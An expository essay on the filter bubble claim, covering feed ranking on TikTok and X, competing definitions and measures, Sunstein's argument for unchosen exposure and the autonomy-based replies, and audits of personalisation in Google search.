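# Filter bubbles and the risks of giving people only what they prefer

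## What the filter bubble claim says

A filter bubble is the narrowed set of information that a personalised service may give people without their choosing it. The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined the term, and in a 2011 book he warned that search engines and social media were building "a unique universe of information for each of us". Ten years earlier, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a related worry about people who use the internet to hear only what they already like. Both were writing about personalisation, which means using data about each person to choose or order content differently for them. Recommender systems do this by predicting which items a person will want and ranking them accordingly. Researchers still disagree about whether filter bubbles exist, partly because they use the term to mean different things.

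### How a feed fills itself

TikTok's For You feed, the stream of short videos on the app's home screen, is one example. According to TikTok, the system records which videos a person has watched, finished, liked, shared or skipped. It retrieves a large number of candidates from the videos that have passed moderation and estimates how likely the person is to like, share, comment on or skip each one, or to watch it for a certain length of time. It combines these estimates into a single score for each video and shows the videos with the highest scores. It then records how the person responds and uses that in its next predictions. The system may also offer a video from a stranger's history if the stranger and this person have both engaged with two of the same videos.

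X, formerly Twitter, has published the form of the calculation. In the documentation of its ranking code, X (2026) gives the score of a post as

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The sum covers things the user might do, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, or muting, blocking or reporting its author. Welcome actions have positive weights and hostile ones have negative weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* pointed out that X did not give the values of the weights. The company's choice of values can change which post ranks higher, even if the user's habits stay the same. In an invented example, a calm explainer has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while an angry post has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply. If likes and replies each count 1, the explainer scores 0.11 and the angry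 post 0.09. If a reply counts 5 instead, the explainer scores 0.15 and the angry post 0.29.

Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. Companies presumably care more about revenue and about whether people come back next year, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. Nobody can trace a user's long-term satisfaction to one post in one session, whereas companies can immediately record what the user does with each post. Engagement is a proxy for that satisfaction, and sometimes a poor one. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

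A feed that fully obeyed user preference would show only what it estimated the user would like most. Large platforms do not quite do this. TikTok replaces some top-ranked videos that are too alike, for instance because they share a soundtrack, and it keeps videos by users under 16 out of the feed. X lowers the scores of authors who keep reappearing. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, users are less likely to see several posts in a row from the same page or group. These departures are fairly modest, since three videos with different soundtracks can still carry the same opinion.

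### What "the user prefers" can mean

Suppose a person taps on celebrity gossip most evenings but tells a survey that she wants science news. Her revealed preference, inferred from her behaviour, is for gossip. Her stated preference, which she gave in the survey, is for science. Her reflective preference is what she would want after thinking it over, and it may match neither. She might want a good deal of science, some gossip at weekends, and no feed at all after eleven at night. A totally obedient system has to follow one of these preferences, and each would lead to a different feed.

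Platforms rely on clicks partly because they can collect huge numbers of them at no extra cost. Survey answers are scarcer, and people may adjust them to sound respectable. Reflective preference is the hardest to determine, since a designer can only infer it. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists treating behaviour as preference among the recurring faults of research in this area.

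The choice between these meanings also affects what people see, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content, but it could also reinforce echo chambers by exposing users to less disagreement.

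### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

People tend to choose content that agrees with their views, which is called selective exposure. They did this with newspapers long before recommender systems existed. In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) describe the Netherlands of the early and middle twentieth century, where Catholics supposedly read a Catholic paper, listened to Catholic radio and joined a Catholic sports club (historians have since questioned how rigid the divisions were). They call the modern equivalent self-selected personalisation. For example, an opponent of immigration might seek out stories about the problems it causes and avoid stories about its benefits. In pre-selected personalisation, a website or advertiser selects the content, often without the user's deliberate choice or knowledge. The filter bubble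 is a form of pre-selected personalisation.

In practice, users' own choices and pre-selection by a service overlap. Someone who opens Facebook because it sorts their feed has chosen to have content pre-selected. Services also differ in how much they ask users about their preferences before inferring them. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues contrast TikTok with other social media, where new users start by stating whom they want to connect with.

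An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated and learn to distrust outsiders. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher Nguyen uses this distrust to distinguish echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which only leave voices out. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble produced by technology. Nguyen imagines a person whose online friends are all clever, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears about every new opera but could miss the news that the country is sliding into fascism, though nobody has lied or hidden anything. Nguyen's example of an echo chamber is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who repeatedly told listeners that the mainstream media were corrupt. This gave them a reason to dismiss a contrary report before they heard it. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but inside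 an echo chamber the same material may confirm what members already believe about outsiders.

Few writers keep to this usage. Bruns (2019) complains in *Filter bubble* that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined his term clearly, and many scholars now treat the two as synonyms. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, separates them by cause. It defines an echo chamber as any enclosed media space that amplifies a message and shields it from rebuttal, however people got there, and a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produced without any active choice by the user. This distinction is sensible for survey researchers, but it leaves out the distrust that leads Nguyen to expect that more exposure will sometimes fail.

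### Four links

The filter bubble claim has four parts: a person's exposure narrows; the system, rather than the person, narrows it; the narrowing changes what the person believes or feels; and this change harms society enough to justify intervention. Any of these can be true without the rest. A music service may come to recommend only jazz to a jazz lover without affecting anyone's politics, and a feed may be one-sided simply because its user follows politicians from one party.

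To show that exposure narrows, a researcher has to compare what people see with what they saw earlier or what they would have seen without personalisation. The comparison should also cover more than one service. The Reuters Institute points out that a person who reads only a partisan newspaper but also watches BBC news still encounters opposing views. Data from Twitter alone would not show this. The Institute's review cites a seven-country survey from 2020 of all the news sources people used. In Britain about 2 per cent of people relied only on left-leaning sources and about 5 per cent only on right-leaning ones; in the United States the two groups together came to more than 10 per cent. In every country these groups were smaller than the group that used no online news at all. The figures depend on what people remember, but the usual alternative, software that logs web browsing, is poor at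 recording what people see inside apps such as Facebook, where much of the personalisation happens.

It is harder to establish whether the user or the system caused the narrowing. Records of ordinary use can't show which, because a person's clicks shape the feed and the feed shapes what they can click on. The cleanest method is to change the ranking at random while leaving users to behave as they like, for example by giving half of them a chronological feed, which contains only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers without a platform's cooperation often use automated accounts that "watch" one kind of video and log what the system offers next. Stray and colleagues caution that these bots stick to one kind of content more than people do, and that studies using them can greatly overstate how much extreme material a real user would see.

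Evidence about beliefs and feelings requires an experiment that changes what people see and then measures what they think by some means other than their clicks. A common measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. One much-cited Facebook experiment measured only what people wrote, so their feelings have to be inferred. Facebook altered the emotional tone of the posts shown to 689,003 users, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive posts and slightly more negative ones. Small average effects are typical of research on media influence. They can coexist with a large effect on a few people, or with a slow one that builds up over years, and a short experiment would miss both.

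Even if all of that were shown, harm to society would need its own evidence, because we cannot infer from a shift in individual attitudes how elections or public debate will fare. Nor can we infer individual effects from regional patterns. If regions with heavy internet use also have more political hostility, the heavy users are not necessarily the hostile ones. How much harm would justify overriding people's choices is a value judgment that measurement cannot settle. Sunstein's case for exposing people to material they did not choose, and the reply that appeals to autonomy, are largely about that judgment.

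Stray and colleagues describe much of this as a loop, in which what people engage with affects what the system shows them, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. Platform designers directly control only the first step. By 2023 researchers had demonstrated each step in at least one setting, usually with small effects. But they had measured each step differently, so nobody could combine the results into evidence for the whole loop.

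### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues coded forty empirical studies and found that researchers looked for the bubble in different places. Some looked at what the system recommends, others at what users click on and consume, and others at what users come to want. If a service offers a broad selection to someone who only opens football videos, that person is in a filter bubble by the second test but not by the first.

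Researchers who study consumption can measure its diversity in two ways. Within-user diversity is how varied the items are that one person consumes, and between-user diversity is how much consumption differs from one person to another. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, define both exactly by placing every item on a numerical scale. Within-user diversity is the variance of the items each person consumed, averaged over people, and between-user diversity is the variance of people's average positions on the scale. They define the strength of the filter bubble as between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity.

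Suppose Ann and Ben each watch two videos, rated for political slant on a scale from 0 to 10. At the start, Ann watches videos at 0 and 4. Her average is 2 and each video is 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. Ben watches videos at 6 and 10, so his average is 8 and his variance is also 4. Their averages are each 3 from the midpoint between them, so between-user diversity is 9. The other rows show three things that might happen next.

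| | Ann | Ben | Within-user | Between-user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 4 | 6, 10 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Both drift towards the middle | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each narrows around their own taste | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Both narrow onto the same videos | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two researchers could correctly draw conflicting conclusions from the last row. Within-user diversity has fallen from 4 to 1, so a researcher who tracks how varied each person's viewing is will report that the bubble has tightened, while one who uses the ratio will report that the bubble has disappeared.

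Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing one item at a time over 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption led to a result close to the second row. Users, including those with unusual tastes, chose more of the popular items near the middle of the range, so people became more alike. The variety within one person's consumption barely changed on average, because it rose for users with unusual tastes and fell for users with common ones. Earlier teams had concluded that recommendations weaken filter bubbles. Measured by the ratio, they do, but in the simulation this happened because users became more alike, not because the average user consumed a wider variety. The simulated users had fixed tastes, so the simulation could not test whether real tastes shift.

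In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted 129 studies, using "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well. Of these, 76 supported the hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. A 2022 Reuters Institute review had found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis and concluded that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more diverse news. The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Most of the supportive studies map who follows or reposts whom and find clusters of like-minded people, but this does not show that a recommender system put them there or that they see nothing else. Surveys that include television and newspapers tend to find that few people are cut off from other views. The count may also overstate support for the hypothesis, since Hartmann and colleagues think it plausible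 that negative findings are harder to publish.

Survey researchers find that politically involved people are less likely to end up in an echo chamber, but several studies of platform data find that the most active users are more likely to. The results may differ partly because a repost records what somebody chose to pass on, while a survey asks about everything they read.

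## Sunstein's argument for exposure people did not choose, and the reply from autonomy

In the mid-1990s Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, described a news service he called the Daily Me, which would give each reader exactly what they wanted. An early version had appeared on a screen at the Lab in the 1980s. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel recalls that the Lab's researchers and sponsors were already discussing the dangers of self-selection and expected the product to fail commercially unless it carried some articles for everybody.

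Cass Sunstein made the Daily Me the starting point of *Republic.com* (2001) and reworked the argument in *Republic.com 2.0* (2007) and *#Republic* (2017). In a shorter version, *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he asks readers to imagine that everyone could design their own supply of news, entertainment and conversation. A football fan could avoid ever seeing the news, and a conservative could avoid ever hearing a liberal. Some services of the time were already moving that way. Zatso assembled a newscast from topics the user had picked, TiVo's video recorders learned a viewer's tastes and suggested programmes, and the head of the search engine Excite said that about 43 per cent of its users had personalised the service.

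Readers of a Daily Me choose the contents themselves, whereas in Pariser's filter bubble a system chooses by guessing what they want. Sunstein's argument applies to both, because he is concerned about what people never come across. Who chooses matters more for the reply from autonomy.

### Consumers and citizens

The argument runs as follows.

1. People in a diverse society can govern themselves well only if they sometimes meet topics and opinions they did not look for, and if many of them have some experiences in common.
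2. General-interest media, such as city newspapers, news magazines and broadcasters, supplied both as a by-product of offering one package to a large audience.
3. Perfect filtering, which gives people what they ask for and nothing else, removes both.
4. A communications system can therefore satisfy every consumer and still fail the same people as citizens.

The unplanned encounters may be small. Somebody who buys a paper for the sport may read a story about Germany while turning to the sports pages. Sunstein compares such media to streets and parks, which American governments must keep open to speakers even when passers-by would prefer quiet. A protester there can reach people who would never have come to a meeting, and the passers-by learn at least that some of their fellow citizens are angry about taxes or the police.

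Sunstein also values shared experiences. When the United States had three television networks, the lead story on the evening news gave millions of strangers something to talk about. Sunstein thinks this helps people see one another as fellow citizens and act accordingly. For example, viewers who learn of a disaster at the same moment may all send money.

Sunstein criticises the ideal of consumer sovereignty, under which people can obtain whatever they want, though he accepts it for most goods. The alternative is citizen sovereignty, or political sovereignty, under which people debate and decide together how their society should work. The press critic Jay Rosen, one of Sunstein's supporters, describes the two as competing for people's time. They can also conflict within one person. A woman who watches football every night might still vote for a tax that funds a public broadcaster. Both choices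 express something she wants, but a service that uses only her viewing data will miss the preference she expressed by voting.

### Why obeying preferences is not neutral

Sunstein objects to simply giving people what they prefer because their preferences depend partly on what has been available to them. Hunter (2002) describes this argument from *Republic.com* in *Philippic.com*, a hostile review of the book. Viewers who have had plenty of local sport and no international news may come to want only sport, and will not feel that anything is missing. Sunstein suggests that this could still count as a loss of freedom.

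Suppose the residents of two towns start with the same tastes, but for ten years one town has a channel that mixes sport with foreign news and the other has a channel with only sport. Demand for foreign news will probably be higher in the town with the mixed channel. A personalised service that then gives everyone what they prefer will provide different news to the two towns, and so preserve a difference that nobody in either town chose.

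This is a good argument against the idea that a completely obedient system merely reflects its users, but it doesn't establish which selection of media is better. A high-minded public broadcaster would also shape people's tastes through what it supplied, and an official could justify almost anything by claiming that viewers would eventually come to like it. Tastes also change on their own. Hunter loved Agatha Christie's novels when young but later lost interest in them, and notes that the designers of early recommender systems always assumed users would have other sources when they got bored.

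### What like-minded groups do

Sunstein's other main support is group polarisation, a finding from social psychology that people who lean the same way tend to end up further in that direction after discussing an issue. Research on it began in 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people how much risk an engineer should accept in leaving a secure job for a better-paid one. Groups recommended more risk than their members had recommended alone, although Stoner had set out to confirm the accepted view that groups decide more cautiously than individuals. Later researchers found that discussion also made opinions more extreme. French students who were mildly critical of the United States, for example, became more critical after talking to one another.

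Psychologists have two main explanations, and Sunstein accepts both. The first is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the view they already lean towards. Suppose that six people lean towards a tax cut, and that each knows three arguments for it and one against, all different. If they share them all, each person hears fifteen new arguments for the cut and only five against. The second is that people want the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position when they learn where the others stand. Sunstein expects larger shifts when members see themselves as sharing an identity, as opponents of high taxes or campaigners for animal rights might. Sunstein (2009) adds that members of a group that has separated itself can discredit outsiders' views, so that nothing interrupts the shift. This is close to what Nguyen means by an echo chamber.

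In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Sunstein tried this with political questions in Colorado. They put 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs into ten groups, most with six members, and kept residents of the two cities separate. Each group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty to combat global warming, whether employers should give preference to members of traditionally disadvantaged groups, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, report that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The gap between the cities widened, and members of the same group agreed more with one another after the discussion.

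In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike after discussion. This helps answer an objection Hunter had raised three years earlier, that people may understate their views at first because they don't yet know what the others think. If so, discussion might only free them to admit what they already believed, without making them more extreme. But people have much less reason to hold back when they answer anonymously, so Hunter's explanation can hardly account for the whole shift.

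The experiment had no mixed groups for comparison, but American courts, where judges sit in panels, offer some evidence on how mixed and one-party groups differ. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports that, according to figures Sunstein gave in a talk, the split between the votes of Republican and Democratic appointees was 10 per cent on mixed panels and 30 per cent on panels appointed entirely by presidents of one party.

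The Colorado result is harder to apply to the internet, because the participants talked face to face about questions the researchers had set. A person who scrolls alone through a one-sided feed still sees a one-sided set of arguments, so the explanation based on arguments may well apply. The explanation based on approval applies less clearly to someone who never posts. The result is therefore better evidence about online discussion groups than about personalised news.

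Movement towards an extreme is not always bad, either. Hunter points out that groups sometimes become more cautious than their members, especially when other people's lives or happiness are at stake. Sunstein concedes that the movements against slavery and for civil rights were extreme in their day, and that discussion among supporters probably made them more so. He defends "enclaves" in which people whom others ignore can work out their views, provided they don't cut themselves off for long.

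Sunstein also worries about cascades, in which people who know little about a subject copy those who spoke before them. If Joan and Mary both think abandoned waste dumps are dangerous, Carl may go along with them, and Don will need a good deal of confidence to disagree with all three. Sunstein's real-world example is Thabo Mbeki, who, as president of South Africa, came across websites denying that HIV causes AIDS and publicly encouraged the doubt. Hunter replies that corrections travel through the same channels as falsehoods. Sunstein agrees, but thinks corrections sometimes arrive much too late.

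### How much would people miss?

Several early critics accepted that citizens need a public sphere but doubted that the internet was destroying it. Some of them were replying to Sunstein's essay "The Daily We", which opened Boston Review's forum *Is the Internet Bad for Democracy?* in the summer of 2001. Ronald Jacobs, who had studied the African-American press, observed that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45 per cent of the internet audience, and that their front pages worked much like a general-interest newspaper. The typical user was online for about ten hours a month, which left plenty of time to encounter disagreement elsewhere. The sociologist Michael Schudson thought that common experience came mostly from everyday life, such as school, Thanksgiving, baseball and illness. He argued that a century earlier it had been easier for Protestants to avoid Catholics and for Democrats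 to avoid Republicans.

Garfinkel had evidence for both sides. He had spent an evening idly searching for his own first name and found an artist, a nineteenth-century bayonet maker and a bedtime story, but Amazon recommended only books like those he had already bought.

Hunter thought the perfect filter was close to science fiction. After Hunter bought two films with Hugh Grant in them, Amazon recommended a third, but what Hunter liked was the screenwriter, Richard Curtis. A record of purchases does not contain the buyer's reasons, and software that learns from the past cannot anticipate a new genre or a change of taste. Hunter added that people in 2001 already filtered heavily through their choice of radio stations and magazines, without any terrifying rise in extremism.

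Sunstein conceded much on this point. In Sunstein and Fallows (2002), an exchange of letters with the journalist James Fallows, he explained that the Daily Me was a thought experiment, meant to show what a system of free expression requires. He believed that many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but he had never suggested that most were. Fallows replied that he was relieved to hear that this "may not be that serious a problem after all". According to Chander's *Whose Republic?*, Sunstein had also conceded to his Boston Review critics that only evidence could show whether more people would use the internet to discover things or to hear echoes of themselves.

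Some of these objections are out of date. Few people now go online for only ten hours a month, and a modern feed updates its predictions after every video, so it handles changing tastes far better than Amazon's old database did. Hunter's point about reasons still holds, since a click remains poor evidence of why somebody clicked. The dilemma Hunter put to Sunstein also still applies. Sunstein's argument works if filtering is perfect, but no real filtering is. If filtering is only somewhat better than before, the harm may be only somewhat greater, and we have to measure it. Surveys of whole news diets reviewed by the Reuters Institute support Hunter here, because they found that few people rely on one political side alone.

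Some critics also doubt that democracy needs the kind of conversation Sunstein has in mind. Hunter, drawing on the legal scholar Edward Rubin, argues that citizens of a modern state deal mainly with government agencies and hardly deliberate with one another, and that much of their political argument is emotional and self-interested. *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, a review of *#Republic* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, likewise questions an ideal of discussion that requires people to rise above their interests and feelings. These criticisms weaken the claim that democracy depends on careful public debate, but they have less force against the more modest claim that voters should sometimes hear what the other side thinks.

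### The remedies, and how they softened

The 2001 book contained six proposals. Sunstein's shorter essay has five of them and leaves out the deliberative domains.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative domains | Online spaces where people with different views discuss public issues | Government could help to pay |
| Disclosure | Broadcasters report, for instance, whether they let opposing views be heard | Companies by choice, otherwise by law |
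| Self-regulation | An industry code against needless sensationalism and in favour of opposing views | Companies, with official encouragement |
| Subsidy | Public money for programmes and websites that encourage debate | Government |
| Links to opponents | A liberal magazine's site links to a conservative one, and the reverse | Sites by choice, otherwise through subsidy or regulation |
| Public sidewalk | The most popular sites show a link to serious material on public issues | Sites by choice, with regulation as a possibility |

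The idea of deliberative domains came from the work of James Fishkin, a political scientist who gave people of varied backgrounds briefing papers and time to question one another. These groups tended to become less polarised. This is consistent with the Colorado result, because polarisation seems to depend on who is in the group and what they are given to read. Hunter doubted that anybody would take part in an online version. Singapore's government had opened a Speakers' Corner in a city park, and Hunter walked past it every day for two weeks without seeing a speaker.

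Hunter calls the two proposals about links "must-carry" rules, the term for laws that make cable companies carry certain channels. This makes them sound firmer than they were, because Sunstein wanted voluntary action first and was not sure that any response would be worthwhile. A hostile review headed *REPUBLIC.COM* quotes the key passage from the book, in which Sunstein suggests that if the conservative *National Review* mentions an environmental group, the name should link to the group's site. If sites would not agree to do this, he thought it "worthwhile considering content-neutral regulation".

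In *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein recommended that sites develop norms of linking to their opponents. *Should It Have Been Called Republic.com 1.5?* finds this a little hypocritical because the book mentions so few of its own critics. The proposals in *#Republic* are weaker still, and a Richmond Fed review calls them "fairly mild". Opposing sites could agree to link to each other, and social media services could show users more content outside their expressed interests.

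The suggestion about social media matters most for recommender systems, because it concerns the ranking itself. Hunter pointed out that a perfect filter would remove the compulsory links in the earlier list along with everything else the user did not want. A service that adds unfamiliar material to its own ranking avoids this problem, though users can still scroll past that material.

### The right to choose

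The legal scholar Eugene Volokh welcomed much of what Sunstein later feared. Volokh (1995), in *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, starts from the point that old media favoured rich speakers and popular tastes. Publishers invested only in what would sell, and distributors kept their limited shelf space for the same things. In an extract reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025), he predicted that new technology would open the market to poorer speakers, make it more varied and take control away from intermediaries. Listeners whose interests three networks had ignored would benefit. By contrast, *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy* argues that cheap speech has failed democracy in important ways.

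Matthew Gaylor, a reviewer whom Hunter quotes, defended choice more fiercely. He thought freedom would end if government made people read what it wanted, "even if it were only a link".

Sunstein replies that freedom involves more than consumer choice, and that his proposals leave that choice intact anyway. He rules out jailing or fining people who refuse to listen. A link to a conservative magazine takes up a little of a reader's screen, but it gives them one more option, and they don't have to click on it.

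This is a fairly complete answer to the objection made on behalf of readers, but it is less convincing as an answer to publishers. A magazine that has to link to its opponents loses some control over its own pages, which is a serious matter in American free speech law. The right to choose also protects the Daily Me more than it protects a modern feed. Someone who has carefully picked ten sources can reasonably object when an outsider adds an eleventh. But readers choose much less of a feed that a company builds by guessing from their clicks, so changing the ranking may override the company's decision more than theirs.

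### The charge of paternalism

Hunter, who is not a libertarian, takes up the libertarians' complaint that Sunstein wants to protect people from themselves. In Hunter's caricature, a viewer who asks for baseball gets a worthy documentary about the Middle East and is told it will do him good. Hunter thinks Americans would never put up with this.

Sunstein has two answers to the objection from autonomy. First, what people were offered in the past helped form their preferences, so leaving those preferences alone is not the same as leaving people free. Second, people's choices about what to read and hear can harm others. Discussion among like-minded people can turn some of them into extremists or leave a country unable to deal with its common problems, and stopping people from harming others is not paternalism.

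The answer from harm to others is stronger, but it depends on facts. Sunstein needs to show that narrow exposure causes the harm and that wider exposure would reduce it, and the second claim does not follow from the first. Experiments in which researchers show people opposing views provide direct evidence on the second claim. The answer from preference formation does not need such evidence, but as we saw, it justifies too much. So the autonomy objection succeeds against a rule defended only as a way to make viewers better informed, and it largely fails against a mild rule supported by good evidence of harm to others.

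### The old media were narrow too

Chander accepts Sunstein's ideal of a republic but questions who was ever included in it. The media that people shared in the broadcasting age was mostly by and about the majority. The poor almost never appeared on American prime-time television, and Latinos rarely did. For minorities, Chander writes, the mass media supplied a "Daily Them". Sunstein had suggested that Israel's former policy of a single television channel helped democracy by giving everyone the same issues to discuss, though he admitted the policy was troublesome. Chander asks whether Muslim and Christian Israelis found that agenda as useful as Jewish Israelis did. His priority would be to get more people online.

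Sunstein holds that his argument never depended on the old media being fair. He calls the internet a boon partly because it broke their monopoly, and he claims only that the old media exposed people to a range of topics and gave them something in common. His defence of enclaves also allows for the groups Chander has in mind.

This does not fully answer the objection. If the common experience left some citizens out, it did not do for them what Sunstein says a republic needs, and bringing it back would not help them. Sunstein can still claim that some shared and unchosen exposure is valuable, but general-interest media used to provide it only to part of the public. Jacobs suggests a way to combine the two concerns. He feared that portals full of stories from the big news agencies would draw readers away from black newspapers, and he wanted Sunstein's links to point to such papers. Unchosen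 exposure would then introduce the majority to the minority's press, which the evening news seldom did.

### Who would decide?

Any rule that requires balance needs someone to decide what counts as balanced. Hunter asks who would rate websites, on what scale, and whether the ratings would apply to foreign sites, chatrooms and email. Often there is no obvious opposing view, as with the sports channel ESPN. Publishers who disliked the rules could also move their sites to another country.

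Sunstein intends "content-neutral regulation" to answer this objection, and for one of his proposals it might. An official can check whether the name of an organisation in an article is a link without knowing the politics of either. But deciding which site is the opposite of a liberal magazine, or which sites treat public issues "in a serious way", depends on content, and a government that made those decisions could favour its friends. This seems to me the hardest objection for Sunstein to answer, and he largely concedes it by retreating from regulation to norms and voluntary agreements. It also applies when a social media company does the job, because an engineer then has to decide what counts as unfamiliar or opposing.

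His recent writing on algorithms puts more weight on choice. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) argue that personalisation benefits consumers in many ways but can harm those who are badly informed or prone to predictable mistakes. They also consider the disadvantages of forbidding it. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help people choose while leaving the decision to them, and that the law might permit or even require. He claims they could preserve autonomy while correcting for poor information and for biases that lead people to harm their own future interests.

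The case for intervening here rests on people's mistakes about their own good, whereas in *Republic.com* and the other earlier books it rested on what people need as citizens. A Choice Engine might well serve somebody's reflective preferences better than a feed based on clicks, but if those preferences did not include politics, it could leave that person as uninformed as the Daily Me would. If the law required such engines, somebody would also have to decide which of our choices are mistakes.

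## Web search: Pariser's example and the audits that tested it

In the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, Eli Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One saw investment information and the other saw news. The first page of results had links about the spill for one friend, but for the other it mentioned the spill only in an advertisement from BP. Pariser opened his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) with this story, which Bruns quotes in *Filter bubble*.

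In 2009, Google began personalising results for all users, including those without an account. Pariser told the New Statesman that two people who googled the same thing used to get the same results but no longer did. A Google engineer had told him that the company could track 57 things about a user, including the font size on their screen.

Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, describes three features of the filter bubble in Pariser's book. Each person is alone in it, nobody inside can know what the filter has removed, and nobody chose to enter. Pariser explained the second feature by comparing Google with a newspaper. Guardian readers know roughly how the paper's editors think, but people searching Google don't know how Google has profiled them.

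The third mark separates Pariser's claim from Sunstein's, which covers people who choose a narrow range of information. Pariser told the New Statesman that he liked Twitter, where he saw conservatives as well as liberals, because "I get to choose". His claim about search is also easier to test than Sunstein's. If it is right, people who type the same words should get different results, and those results should lean towards what each person already thinks.

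The BP story is weak evidence even for the first half of this claim, and it does not support the second. Pariser describes both friends as educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, so politics can hardly explain why their results differed. He also did not report whether one woman searching on two computers would have got the same results on both. In 2011, the journalist Jacob Weisberg reported a slightly better test in Slate. Five volunteers, from a Republican on Wall Street to a self-described "quasi-socialist", searched for "Ryan Plan", "Obamacare" and two congressmen. Their results differed only in small ways that had no apparent connection with their politics. Five volunteers are also too few to generalize from, but researchers soon ran larger tests.

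### The same words from different people

A search engine can return different pages for the same search for reasons unrelated to the user. Its index changes by the hour, its data centres are not perfectly synchronised, and the company constantly tests small changes on some visitors. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 paper, found a way to subtract this noise. They paid 200 Americans with Google accounts two dollars each to let their browsers run 80 searches. Each time, two newly created accounts ran the same search at the same moment. Any differences between the new accounts' results were noise, and any further differences between their results and the real user's came from personalisation.

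On average, a result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a real user and a new account than between the two new accounts. This is a little over one additional differing result on a page of ten. The figure was 15.8 percentage points for 100 users of Microsoft's Bing. The top results varied less than those further down. The researchers read the pages that differed most on Google and found that most of the personalisation reflected where people lived. For example, searches for shops such as Gap and Home Depot brought up local branches.

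To find out what else mattered, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as age, sex, browser or location, and had each run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Some accounts also built up a history of searches, clicks or visits to websites typical of a certain income or ethnic group. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. In the most direct test of Pariser's idea, ten accounts each ran 24 news searches a day and always clicked one assigned news site, such as Fox News, if it appeared. After a month, the assigned sites ranked no higher for these accounts than for an account that never clicked. Google did use people's history for about ten minutes. For example, somebody who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters was shown its shops in Hawaii.

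These accounts had only a month of artificial history, and real users may have had years. A German project studied real users before the federal election of September 2017. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed results from more than 1,500 volunteers whose browsers searched Google and Google News every four hours for the names of seven parties and nine politicians. According to Bruns, the researchers denied that algorithms were creating or hardening filter bubbles that isolate people. Dahlgren reports, apparently from the same project, that between 1 and 3 per cent of users' identical political searches returned very different results.

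The volunteers selected themselves, many of them presumably through the news site Spiegel Online, which publicised the project. The choice of search terms is a bigger limitation. A search for a politician's name mostly returns the politician's own website and social media accounts, which leaves Google little room to personalise. A search for "refugees" or "rents" would have been a harder test.

Two other studies from 2018 looked at Google News. Haim, Graefe and Brosius tested it in Germany, using both interests that users had stated and interests that Google had to infer. Inferred interests had a small effect on the diversity of content, and the researchers found no other support for the filter bubble. They also found that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many people read. In the United States, Nechushtai and Lewis found that Google News sent people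 overwhelmingly to long-established national newspapers and television networks.

Until then, Google seemed hardly to use a person's history. Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, found that it did. They ran 150 automated users in 25 American cities from October 2020 to February 2021. A third behaved like Democrats and a third like Republicans, visiting partisan websites and making partisan searches every day. The rest had no political leaning. All of them entered the same popular queries about the election. Two users typically had about six of eight results in common, though this comparison includes some of the noise that Hannák and colleagues subtracted. But the more often a user had visited their favourite websites, the more of those websites appeared on their first page of results, even though none of the users had logged in.

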